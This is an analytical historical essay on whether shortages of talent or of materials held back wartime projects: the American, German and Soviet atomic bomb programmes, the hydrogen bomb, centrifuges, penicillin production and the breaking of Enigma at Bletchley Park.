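Ord thinks the implosion bomb probably could not have been ready in time without von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and the physicist Edward Teller. Bethe, in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, credits Teller with being the first to suggest that implosion would squeeze the material beyond its normal density, but says Teller declined to lead the detailed calculations, so Los Alamos brought in British scientists under Peierls to do them. Bethe wrote this in 1954 and says he was somewhat angry at the time, but he had been Teller's manager and was describing his own decisions. If he is right, Teller's ideas mattered, but others could replace him in the months of calculation that followed.

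More staff did help with implosion. The Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design* describes continuing shortages, above all of physicists, and a procurement system slowed by secrecy. In the autumn of 1944 Conant sent Los Alamos as many scientists as other parts of the project could spare and hired every civilian machinist he could find, while the army supplied enlisted men with technical skills. Oppenheimer approved a design in March 1945, eight months after the reorganisation. By this stage the problem consisted of many separate tasks that people could work on at the same time, whereas the critical mass problem had needed one person to ask the right question.

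Plutonium began to arrive in quantity in May, about two months after the design was settled, but the device still had to be built. The leaders had scheduled a test for 4 July, and SAH Archipedia attributes its postponement to trouble casting the explosive parts. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the test, recalls in *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test* that the date was 13 July for most of June. On 30 June each division leader gave the earliest date by which his work could be ready, and the test moved to 16 July. The plutonium core reached the site on 12 July, according to the Department of Energy (2013).

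The castings would still have held up the test if Hanford had delivered its plutonium in March. Having the castings ready in May might have brought the test forward by some weeks, but plutonium supply would then have become the limit. The main limit at the end was therefore probably turning the implosion design into reliable parts, though only by a small margin. Some of that work was skilled manufacturing rather than physics.

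Ord finds it remarkable that the uranium and plutonium bombs, which posed such different problems, were dropped three days apart after three years of work. He thinks this was partly coincidence and partly the result of accurate planning by managers who could put more resources into whichever bomb was falling behind. Managers who do this well tend to produce a near tie, whichever input was scarcer at first. The three-day gap may also make the finish look closer than it was, since the bombing dates depended on weather and orders. The plutonium device had worked three weeks before Hiroshima, and most of the uranium bomb had left for the Pacific on 14 July, according to *The Trinity Test*.

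But managers could shift resources only to a limited extent. Kistiakowsky's explosives experts could not have sped up uranium separation at Oak Ridge, and more calutrons would not have improved the explosive castings. The uranium bomb was held up mainly by the supply of uranium and the plutonium bomb mainly by the work on implosion, so neither talent nor material alone determined when both were ready.

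### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb takes much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and needs a fission bomb to ignite it. Physicists had the general idea in 1942. Chadwick (2026), in *The spark of the Super*, credits Fermi with the idea, while Bethe credits Teller. Teller spent years promoting a design later known as the Classical Super, but repeated calculations indicated that it would lose energy faster than it produced energy. In January 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered a full-scale programme, although nobody knew how to build the weapon.

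After Truman's order, the project had more political support and staff but still lacked its central idea. The theoretical division at Los Alamos grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950, according to figures Bethe quotes from the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury. The bomb's prospects got worse over the same months. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett checked Teller's earlier calculations by hand and found that the Super would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare radioactive form of hydrogen. That summer Ulam and Fermi found further problems.

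In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said that adding people between January 1950 and early 1951 could not have brought more progress. But few eminent physicists came. In the memoir excerpted in the National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, the physicist Kenneth Ford, who joined as a young man, counted only three senior full-time recruits. So 1950 is good evidence that an ordinary expansion didn't help, but we can't tell from it what ten more people of Fermi's standing would have done.

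The idea came in early 1951, when Ulam proposed a new way to compress the fusion fuel and Teller improved on it. They issued a joint report on 9 March, and Teller worked out the second part within about a month. The first full test, codenamed Ivy Mike, followed on 1 November 1952. The idea therefore came almost fourteen months after Truman's order, and turning it into a working device took about twenty more.

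Bethe compared his surprise at the idea to physicists' surprise at the discovery of fission, and he warned administrators not to count on such miracles. He also noted that Ulam had made his contribution while studying fission weapons, so a larger effort aimed directly at the Super might have missed it. Richard Garwin, who helped design the Mike device, was less impressed, and Chadwick quotes him as saying, "Teller then thought of something everyone should have known."

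The Soviet and British programs give Garwin some support. Soviet scientists tested their first true hydrogen bomb in 1955 and the British theirs in 1957. Chadwick describes their progress as independent, although it helped them to know that the Americans had succeeded. Still, if three countries could find a solution within about six years, it probably did not depend on one irreplaceable person.

#### Tritium and computing

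The shortage of tritium was a problem only for the Super, a design that had other faults. The United States had no plant designed to make tritium on a large scale. A crash programme to build one in 1946 would have supplied fuel for the Super, but the Super would probably still have failed. The Mike device used liquid deuterium, a much more abundant form of hydrogen. It needed new equipment to liquefy the fuel, but because of the new idea it did not need the huge supply of tritium that the Super did.

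Computing is harder to judge. According to the conclusion of *Igniting the Light Elements*, a thesis on the history of the project and its many technical and institutional obstacles, no machine could run a full calculation of the Super until the Los Alamos computer MANIAC was ready in 1952. Bethe says that by then the new machines could do in days what would have taken months with the means available in 1947.

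People could do some of this computing without machines, though slowly. Von Neumann estimated that a hundred or more human calculators could have solved the Super problem over several years, but Los Alamos lacked the money and housing for them. Soviet scientists used teams of human calculators for the device they tested in 1953, which got most of its power from fission. A lack of computers therefore did not rule out every kind of thermonuclear weapon.

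With faster computers in the 1940s, Teller would mainly have learned sooner that the Super was a bad design. Bethe saw no reason to think this would have led anyone to the better idea. But that idea came within a year of Ulam's discouraging results in 1950, and Bethe himself believed that Teller's despair had spurred him on. One sequence of events is weak evidence, but the shortage of computing may have delayed the better idea by prolonging work on the Super.

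#### The dispute over lost years

In 1953 a congressional committee asked leading scientists how much time the country had lost on the hydrogen bomb. Teller answered four years and five months, counting from September 1945. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined the project, thought that a start in 1946 would have put it four years ahead. Bethe replied that no years were lost between 1946 and 1949. He thought the project needed the idea, a capable team, efficient fission bombs and fast computers. He considered the fission bomb perhaps the most important, and said that Los Alamos did not understand fission weapons well enough until 1950 or 1951.

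Teller and Bethe were both defending their own conduct. Bethe has the better argument about the Super, since an earlier start would have put most of the extra effort into a design that did not work. But he also concedes that trained people were perhaps the scarcest thing after the war, when the theoretical division shrank from over thirty scientists to eight. A bigger group might have found the flaw in the Super sooner, and might also have improved the fission bombs sooner. It seems safer to conclude that if the idea had come earlier, the test would have too, but by a smaller margin.

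Once the idea existed, the project could make good use of staff and machines. Thermonuclear work took up more than half of the laboratory's development effort, and the scientists finished the theoretical design of Mike in June 1952. Teller had left in 1951 after disagreeing with Bradbury about the schedule and who should lead the work, but the test still took place on time. Garwin believed that Teller would have slowed the engineers down, because he could not stop proposing changes. A person's marginal value to a project can evidently fall very quickly. Teller may have saved the project months in the spring of 1951, but by the autumn his presence may have slowed it down.

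The missing idea had delayed the first test, but material became a limit again when the goal changed to a practical weapon. The Mike device was too large to be one. A more compact design needed a separated form of lithium, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, had no plant to produce it. Fermi warned that this would delay a test by two years. The shortage helped to delay the first practical bomb, which the United States did not test until 1954.

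### The centrifuge

A gas centrifuge separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast. According to Ord, it eventually became about fifty times as efficient as the methods the Manhattan Project used at Oak Ridge. The American, British and Soviet teams all tried it during the war and abandoned it.

The American centrifuge project failed despite its early funding. In 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). But all the work was done in one laboratory, under Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia. His machines used a lot of energy and broke down after short runs, and the army withdrew its support in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum.

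In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held prisoner in the Soviet Union, and a few colleagues built a centrifuge that ran reliably. R. Scott Kemp, in an article that Wellerstein draws on, found that the group's improvements relied on engineering methods older than the Manhattan Project, and concluded that the technology of the day had not held Beams back. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then made only small changes to it.

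The project's leaders famously paid for several enrichment methods at once, but Wellerstein points out that they usually gave each method to one laboratory under one leading scientist. If that scientist chose the wrong approach, nobody else was working on an alternative. A second centrifuge team would have cost very little compared with the diffusion plant. It would have needed scarce engineers and physicists, but its success could have saved an enormous amount of construction.

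It is less certain that a second team would have succeeded before 1945. *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* (Broad, 2004) describes Zippe's work as a series of gradual advances with "no flash of insight". If so, the centrifuge needed years of development more than a single insight, and the war might have ended before a second team finished. After the war, the Americans lost interest because gaseous diffusion worked well enough for them. In 1958 and 1959 Zippe went to the University of Virginia and showed Beams's colleagues how to build a working centrifuge.

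## Why the German and Soviet bomb programmes were slower

Germany began official work on uranium in April 1939, six months before President Roosevelt's Uranium Committee first met, but its physicists had not achieved even a chain reaction by the end of the war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Both countries had capable nuclear physicists, but neither had plants like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge during the war. Governments build such plants only after deciding to make a bomb, so their absence could be the result of an earlier failure rather than the main reason the programmes were slower.

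### Germany's rival reactor groups

The German army took control of most uranium research in September 1939. Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, ran experiments at Gottow, near Berlin. Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel laureate who became the programme's leading theorist, worked in Leipzig and then in Berlin. The two men competed for the same uranium and heavy water. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) counts about 20 experimental reactors, then called piles, in Germany and about 60 in the United States.

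Until the middle of 1942, Germany was roughly level with the United States in getting a pile to produce more neutrons than it absorbed. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that piles in Leipzig and Chicago first did this within a month or two of each other. But the Leipzig pile contained 140 kg of heavy water, while the Chicago pile contained some 32 tonnes of graphite. Heisenberg and Robert Döpel predicted they could achieve a chain reaction with about 10 tons of uranium metal and 5 tons of heavy water. They never got that much heavy water, and a hydrogen explosion destroyed the Leipzig pile in June 1942.

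Heisenberg's group also used a poor reactor layout. A reactor needs a moderator, such as heavy water or graphite, to slow neutrons down. It works best when lumps of uranium sit apart in the moderator, because neutrons can then slow down without the uranium-238 capturing them. Diebner thought of this in the first half of 1942, and by late 1943 his suspended cubes of uranium had given the best results in Germany. Heisenberg kept using flat plates until the end of 1944. Ord dates the first German lattice of this kind to February 1945, which is true only of Heisenberg's group.

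Germany had the right idea almost three years before Heisenberg, its leading physicist, used it. More physicists would not obviously have shortened that delay, since he already had a rival's results to learn from.

### How close the last reactor came

In early 1945 Heisenberg's team built its last pile, B8, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in south-west Germany. They finally adopted Diebner's design and hung 664 uranium cubes in a tank of heavy water. The pile did not sustain a chain reaction. Heisenberg wrote after the war that a little more uranium, or a pile just under 50% larger, would probably have been enough.

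*Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) seemed to confirm that the rivalry had been decisive. Koeth and Hiebert found American records of about 400 more cubes from Diebner's group. An earlier simulation had suggested that the B8 reactor needed about 50% more cubes, or roughly 1,000 in total, and the two groups together had 1,064.

A more detailed simulation contradicts this, although Koeth and Hiebert co-authored it. In *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, Park, Zhao and colleagues modelled the pile from its original specifications and a 1947 American measurement of the purity of its heavy water. They calculated its multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in each generation divided by the number in the previous one. A chain reaction sustains itself only if this factor is at least 1.

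| | Uranium cubes | Heavy water, litres | Multiplication factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B8 as built | 664 | 1,400 | 0.938 |
| Needed, according to Heisenberg | 664 or slightly more | about 2,100 | 1 |
| Needed, according to Park and colleagues | 1,500 | 3,390 | 1 |
| Total German production | enough for 2,374 | 2,643 | |

B8 was only about 6% short of the required factor, but it needed more than twice as much uranium and heavy water to reach it. Germany had produced plenty of uranium metal, but even if the two groups had pooled all their heavy water, they would have been about 750 litres short. Pooling the uranium would therefore not have been enough, and Diebner's extra cubes had a shadow price of zero, at least for this design.

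The amount of uranium metal Germany had is uncertain. Popp and colleagues put it at 13.7 tonnes instead of 5.5, though the higher figure would only make heavy water more clearly the scarce input. The purity of the heavy water also had a strong effect in the simulation. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, moisture from the air was diluting the German stocks, so better storage might have narrowed the gap.

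It is also disputed whether the team was trying to reach a chain reaction at all. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, argue that the reactor experiments never attempted one. B8 had no control rods, only a block of neutron-absorbing cadmium to throw in if the reaction ran away. Reed instead attributes the missing control rods to Heisenberg's mistaken belief that a pile would stabilise itself at about 800°C.

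Even if B8 had worked, it would not have brought Germany close to a bomb. A reactor makes about three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. The first American heavy-water reactor held more than four times as much heavy water as B8 and ran at 0.3 megawatts. At that power, making the 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb would have taken about 73 years.

### Graphite and Norwegian heavy water

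Germany needed heavy water because its scientists had ruled out graphite. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how far slow neutrons travel through graphite before being absorbed. He got about 35 cm, but the accepted value is about 50 cm. Many accounts treat this as the blunder that ruined the German programme. Ord calls the result an error, as does Reed's 2020 survey.

Popp and colleagues, who include Reed, now say that Bothe measured correctly and that German graphite was worse. Park and colleagues' figures support this. The purest graphite German industry could supply in quantity captured neutrons about twice as readily as ordinary American graphite, which the Americans then purified further.

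If this is right, the mistake was to assume that a result for one material held for carbon in general. Enrico Fermi's group in the United States bought graphite from three companies and tested thirteen kinds. Bothe's colleagues could have done the same without a great physicist, but they needed purer graphite and a reason to look for it. The measurement may not have caused the army to choose heavy water, since Popp and colleagues date that decision to May 1940, eight months before the experiment usually blamed for it.

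Very pure graphite would have given Germany a second route to a reactor. Fermi's first self-sustaining reactor used 385 tons of graphite and about 46 tons of uranium metal and oxide. Diebner put 25 tons of uranium oxide into a single pile in 1942, so Germany might have been able to get enough uranium. But producing several hundred tons of very pure graphite would have required a serious industrial effort.

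Germany got its heavy water from a Norwegian fertiliser plant that its forces had captured in 1940. The plant produced 10 kg a month at first, and eventually 180 kg using a better process developed by the chemist Paul Harteck. Norwegian commandos damaged the plant in February 1943, American bombers hit it that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock in February 1944. The 750 litres that Germany lacked in 1945 was about four and a half months of production at the plant's highest rate. The attacks may well have prevented a German chain reaction, even if they did not prevent a German bomb.

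The Allies caused only part of the shortage. Germany could have built its own heavy water plants, and *An Early History of Heavy Water* describes how disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben over price and patents delayed one for a year. The Manhattan Project's plants had made about 30 tonnes by the end of 1945, more than ten times the German total, for a reactor design that the project kept mainly as a backup. Heavy water was the resource that limited the German reactor, but largely because nobody in authority thought the reactor was worth a large plant.

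### The decision of 1942

The American and German governments reconsidered their uranium programmes within weeks of each other. In November 1941 a committee of American scientists reported that a full effort, costing $80–130 million, could produce bombs in three or four years. Roosevelt approved the committee's recommendations. On 5 December Erich Schumann, who oversaw the German army's research, told the institutes that their work was justified only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. The German advance had stalled outside Moscow and the economy was under strain. The army soon cut its funding and handed most of the project to a civilian research council.

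In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some buildings, including a bunker for a large reactor. Popp and colleagues put the whole wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks. The V-2 rocket programme cost about 2 billion marks, which they estimate was as great a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one.

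Germany could therefore afford one project of roughly this size. Popp and colleagues conclude that it still could not have built a uranium bomb, because plants like those at Oak Ridge needed too much money, labour and electricity and were easy to bomb. The electricity argument is fairly weak, since the calutron plant used just under a billion kilowatt-hours a year, slightly more than 1% of German production in 1943. The threat of bombing is a better reason, as is the difficulty American engineers had in making calutrons work even without the threat of attack.

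Plutonium was more plausible, since Hanford cost only about half as much as the V-2 programme. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun a determined project by mid-1940, though they rate the chance as small. Their timetable assumes four years of work without major delays. A project approved at the meeting with Speer in June 1942 would therefore have finished in mid-1946, a year after Germany surrendered. The meeting may have come too late to affect the war, whatever Heisenberg had said.

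A programme that started in 1940 would also have lacked a working cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles in a magnetic field and the only way to make samples of plutonium before there were reactors. In 1939 the United States had nine cyclotrons, while Germany had none apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn. Bothe was building one at Heidelberg, but he got no support from the army and finished it only near the end of the war. Germany also captured a working cyclotron in Copenhagen and an unfinished one in Paris. Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring the Danish machine to Germany, and the physicist Wolfgang Gentner kept the uranium researchers away from the French one.

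### What the German physicists understood

After Germany surrendered, the British interned ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg told Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, because he had not believed that anyone could get it pure. He then sketched an argument that implied about a ton. Roughly a week later he gave the others a lecture with a much better calculation.

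*Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Bethe's conclusion that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb, and that he had lacked critical information which he "could have derived" if he had tried. This seems the best reading of the transcripts. Heisenberg's calculation in August 1945 was wrong by a factor of twenty, an error he would hardly have made if he had seriously designed a bomb. He corrected it within a week, which suggests that he had been capable of doing the calculation.

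Historians disagree more about why he had not tried.

- Mark Walker, the leading historian of the programme, argues that a new weapon had low priority while Germany seemed to be winning, and that by 1942 the army needed quicker results. He thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had, and explains Heisenberg's ignorance at Farm Hall as temporary confusion. An army report of February 1942, which put the explosive needed for a bomb at roughly 10 to 100 kg, gives him some support, although it gave no calculation for the figure.
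- Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg had believed since 1940 that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, so that a scientific error made the project look hopeless.
- The journalist Thomas Powers believed that Heisenberg and his colleagues deliberately held back. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, makes a milder claim. In his view Heisenberg honestly judged the bomb impracticable in wartime and was relieved that this spared him a moral choice.
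- Popp and colleagues reject the idea that the bomb programme failed, because they think it never started. They write that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, and that no one asked them for an account on which a government could base a decision.

The Farm Hall transcripts count most clearly against Powers's theory. The scientists at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, and Reed describes how they claimed moral restraint only after they realised how far behind they were. Rose's theory is harder to dismiss, but the transcripts are equally consistent with Heisenberg never having done the calculation, and conversations from 1945 are weak evidence of what he believed in 1940.

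Nazi Germany's expulsion of scientists also mattered. Frisch and Peierls, who wrote the British memorandum, were refugees from Nazi rule, and Peierls had once been Heisenberg's student. Germany still had people who could have done the same work, as Heisenberg's lecture showed. But it had fewer theorists, and fewer who badly wanted to know the answer, so it was less likely that one of them would ask the question in time.

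### Soviet uranium and the reactor layout

Soviet physicists avoided some of the German and American mistakes. They worked out for themselves that a bomb must use fast neutrons, and in 1940 they correctly measured how well graphite works as a moderator and published the result. But they considered only reactors with uranium mixed evenly into the moderator, and calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. They had no way to enrich uranium in quantity, so it seemed they could not build a reactor.

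After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government gave its bomb programme much lower priority. When it revived the programme in 1943, it assigned only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. That year, Soviet spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. Ord writes that this led the Soviet physicists to consider uneven arrangements, and they found the lattice almost immediately. They had evidently been capable of finding it before, and the report helped mainly by letting them know there was something to find. They also learned from espionage that a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb.

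The Soviet programme could not do much in 1943 because the country had only a couple of tonnes of uranium. That might have been enough for a heavy-water reactor, but the country had very little heavy water and no plant to make it. A graphite reactor needed far more uranium.

*Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) reproduces part of a report in which Igor Kurchatov and a colleague said that, by August 1945, their laboratory had enough data to design and build graphite reactors, heavy-water reactors and gaseous diffusion plants. They were seeking support, and Soviet engineers later had serious trouble with diffusion, but the claim was accurate for the graphite reactor. The first Soviet reactor, F-1, achieved a chain reaction on 25 December 1946. It contained 400 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium metal, about 25 times as much uranium as the whole country had in 1943.

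Some of the extra uranium came from Germany, where Soviet search teams found roughly 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in 1945. The Soviet Union also recruited German specialists, some against their will. The most useful was probably Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium for the German programme and then set up the manufacture of pure uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow. F-1 needed metal, and Riehl knew how to make it from the captured oxide. Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved a year, but part of that saving may have been due to the people who knew how to refine it.

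Enriched uranium came too late for the first Soviet bomb. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, the Soviet plants had enriched uranium to only 40% by 1949. A team then worked around the clock for a month, using experimental electromagnetic equipment to enrich some of this material further and produce 400 grams of weapons-grade uranium.

### The surge after Hiroshima

Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. Ord explains that a government gets nothing from paying for part of a bomb, and that before Hiroshima nobody knew for certain whether a whole one was affordable or whether the work would take years or decades. The explosion answered both questions for every other country.

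The reactor followed sixteen months later. The sudden increase in commitment may have sped up the work a lot, but we cannot tell how much of the gain came from Stalin's order alone, because other things changed at about the same time. Soviet forces had just acquired the German uranium and the German specialists, and the end of the war had freed industry and labour. On 12 August the American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of reactors, plutonium production and isotope separation.

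The Soviet uranium supply also depended partly on how much priority the government gave the bomb. The country had its own deposits, and the government could have sent more geologists and miners to them in 1943 if it had wanted a bomb badly enough. But the country was fighting for survival and needed its miners elsewhere.

### How much time the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, became Peierls's assistant in May 1941 and later worked at Los Alamos. *Bruno Touschek in Glasgow. The making of a theoretical physicist* (2020) dates Fuchs's spying to his time with Peierls, while *The atomic bomb* dates it from roughly 1943. Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied that design. Other spies supplied information about reactors. Reed describes F-1 as a copy of a small test reactor at Hanford and notes that nobody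 knows how the plans reached the Soviet Union.

Some espionage was of little use. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over a sample of uranium-233, another isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. But *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) concludes that the spies in Canada revealed nothing directly relevant to weapon design.

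Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet programme differ by a factor of about two. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy judged that Fuchs, Nunn May and two others had together advanced the programme by at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that the intelligence saved two to three years. Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design in 1951, which fits the earlier of Holloway's dates. But by then they had gained experience from the copied bomb, and they might have taken longer without that experience.

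The bomb design from Fuchs could save the Soviet programme time only if its own designers would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready. The first Soviet production reactor started in June 1948, and the programme did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until about the middle of 1949. The Soviet design laboratory opened in 1946, so its staff had about three years, whereas Los Alamos had needed about two to develop implosion. Without Fuchs, the Soviet designers might have taken longer than Los Alamos, which had an extraordinary concentration of talent. Even so, much of the design time his information saved probably did not make the bomb ready sooner, because the programme still had to wait for plutonium.

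Reactor secrets may have been more useful, because the lack of reactors was holding up the whole programme. But the Smyth Report limited their value, since from August 1945 Soviet scientists could read openly that a graphite reactor worked with natural uranium. The report's first edition also contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, the problem that had shut down the first Hanford reactor. American censors cut the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that it was important. Without spies, Soviet scientists would have lost the two years of preparation between 1943 and the report, though they had too little uranium to make full use of that time.

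### Which change would have helped most

More heavy water, either from Norway or from a plant in Germany, would have helped the German reactor most. A sound calculation of the critical mass in early 1940 would have done most for a German bomb, provided that it persuaded the army to start a large project. That is a big assumption, because the British memorandum took more than a year to lead to an official report, and the Americans initially left that report in a filing cabinet. Even if Germany had decided promptly, it would have needed cyclotrons and heavy-water plants that did not exist, and its factories would have had to survive the bombing. The calculation would have given Germany a small chance of a bomb during the war, while extra uranium, better graphite or a different answer to Speer in 1942 would probably have given it none.

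More uranium would probably have sped up the Soviet programme more than additional spies, although losing its spies may have slowed it more than losing uranium. Without its spies, the programme might have taken two or three years longer, compared with about one year longer without the German uranium. But more spies after 1943 would not have helped much, because the scientists already had more information than they could use. If they had obtained 50 tonnes of uranium in 1943, along with the means to refine it and enough pure graphite, they could have built the F-1 reactor perhaps two years earlier.

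Fixing one shortage would not have been enough for Japan. By Ord's account, it quickly assembled about 100 researchers in 1941 and had two cyclotrons, but uranium was a serious constraint. The physicist Yoshio Nishina's group in Tokyo tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion without success, and an air raid destroyed its equipment in April 1945. More uranium would have been of little use without an enrichment plant, which Japan did not have the spare industry to build.

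## From a laboratory result to mass supply: penicillin, codebreaking, rubber and jet engines

When the bomb programmes began, nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. In four other wartime projects, people already had something that worked, but not enough of it: a drug that had helped a few patients, a method of breaking a cipher, a recipe for artificial rubber, and a jet engine that ran on a test stand.

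One way to overcome a shortage was to scale up, producing far more of a thing that already worked. Another was to design around the scarce material, changing the product or the process to need less of it, as Chinese AI developers have since done with chips. Scaling up can require talent as well as money and labour, because a process that works in a flask may fail in a tank, and few people may know how to fix it. Designing around a shortage depends more obviously on talent, and it usually makes the product worse or more expensive in some other way.

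### Penicillin

In 1929 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, reported that a mould produced a substance that killed bacteria. He called the substance penicillin. By 1941 a team at Oxford under Howard Florey had extracted only enough to treat six patients, according to MIT Technology Review. The mould grew as a mat on top of a shallow liquid, so making more penicillin meant filling and emptying more bottles.

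Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States that summer. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Heatley worked with Andrew Moyer, an expert on feeding moulds. The USDA Agricultural Research Service credits them with raising the yield tenfold by adding corn steep liquor, a by-product of milling maize. Moyer then doubled the yield by adding milk sugar. Even so, by March 1942 the four drug companies that had agreed to try large-scale production had made only enough penicillin to treat a single patient, and more bottles for growing the mould would hardly have helped at that stage.

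Better moulds greatly increased penicillin yields. Charles Thom, the department's leading mould specialist, had about 1,000 strains of *Penicillium*, but only one besides Fleming's made penicillin, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Researchers then searched spoiled food and soil for better strains. *Structural Variation among Wild and Industrial Strains of Penicillium chrysogenum* reports that nearly all the strains they collected made some penicillin, but very few came close to the best. The best strain grew on a cantaloupe from a Peoria market and yielded six times as much as Fleming's mould. At the University of Wisconsin, John Stauffer and Myron Backus exposed a promising strain to ultraviolet light to cause mutations, and eventually isolated a mutant called Q-176. Robert Burris, a biochemist on the project, recalled in an interview quoted by UW–Madison that this "doubled the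 production in a month".

The other big change was to grow the mould throughout a deep tank instead of on a surface. The mould needs oxygen, so engineers had to pump in air and stir the liquid while keeping out microbes that could spoil the whole batch. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics* reports that the mould grew faster and produced more penicillin in deep tanks than on a surface. Time's *Penicillin Production*, a wartime news report, said tanks had cut the shortest growing cycle from six days to three and helped cut the price by nearly 85%.

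If the gains from the broth, the sugar and the cantaloupe strain multiply, they come to 120-fold, before counting Q-176 or the tanks. That figure is rough, because nobody measured the gains together from one starting point. But it suggests that a handful of people who understood moulds cut the tank space needed for a given output to something like a hundredth of what the 1941 mould and broth would have required.

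American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. Time put the dose for severe blood poisoning at a million units. At that dose, the 1943 output would have treated about 21,000 such patients and the 1945 output about seven million.

Companies could expand penicillin production quickly partly because they had done similar work before. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes that American firms already grew moulds in large vats to make acids, and that Pfizer had used a mould to make citric acid since 1919. Britain had the scientists who first purified the drug, but *Distillations* says that Britain's chemical industry was already working at full capacity and that only the United States had the necessary production skills. *Alexander Fleming* adds that air raids and shortages of workers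 and raw materials held back British production. Because Britain was short of both fermentation experts and spare plant, we cannot tell from comparing the two countries which shortage did more harm.

#### The attempt to make penicillin without mould

Many chemists expected to build the penicillin molecule from simpler chemicals, which would have made the mould unnecessary. *Building a bio-based industry in the Middle East* attributes most of the delay between Fleming's discovery and industrial production to this belief. That seems too strong, because nobody before the Oxford team had purified enough penicillin to show what it could do in a patient. But the belief persisted, and during the war Britain and the United States ran a large joint effort to synthesise the drug, which produced no usable supply before the war ended.

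Chemists trying to synthesize penicillin disagreed about its structure until 1945, when the crystallographer Dorothy Hodgkin settled the question with X-rays. The molecule contains a strained ring of four atoms that breaks easily, and the usual methods of synthesis destroyed the ring. John Sheehan, a chemist at MIT, achieved the first practical complete synthesis in 1957.

More chemists could have tried more routes, but they would still have lacked penicillin's structure and a gentle enough way to close the ring. Los Alamos was in a similar position in 1950, when its theoretical division grew by more than half without finding a workable hydrogen bomb. The attempt to synthesize penicillin was still reasonable at the time, because a cheap synthesis would have replaced all the fermentation tanks. Moving the organic chemists to Peoria might not have gained much either, because they were not the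 people the fermentation plants needed most. Scientists in a race are not interchangeable, and for penicillin in 1942, one more person who knew how to feed and breed moulds was probably worth as much as a great many organic chemists.

### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

German forces enciphered their radio messages with Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another by passing an electric current through a set of turning rotors. To read a message, the recipient needed an identical machine with the same settings, which the International Churchill Society says typically changed every day.

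Operators of the army and air force Enigma chose three rotors from a set of five and put them in order, which gave 60 possibilities. Each rotor had 26 positions, so each order had 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. Ten cables on a plugboard also swapped letters in pairs, in about 150 trillion possible arrangements. Multiplying these gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, far too many to try one by one.

Polish mathematicians had broken earlier versions of Enigma and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. The mathematician Alan Turing joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park that September and worked on a method based on "cribs", guesses at words in the original message. *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* calls this method far more powerful than the one behind the Polish machine.

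Enigma never replaced a letter with itself, so a codebreaker could slide the crib along the intercepted text and reject every position where the same letter appeared in both. With a crib of 20 letters, this eliminates a little over half of the wrong positions. In the remaining positions, the paired letters often form loops. For example, A may pair with K at the third letter, K with R at the eighth, and R with A at the twelfth.

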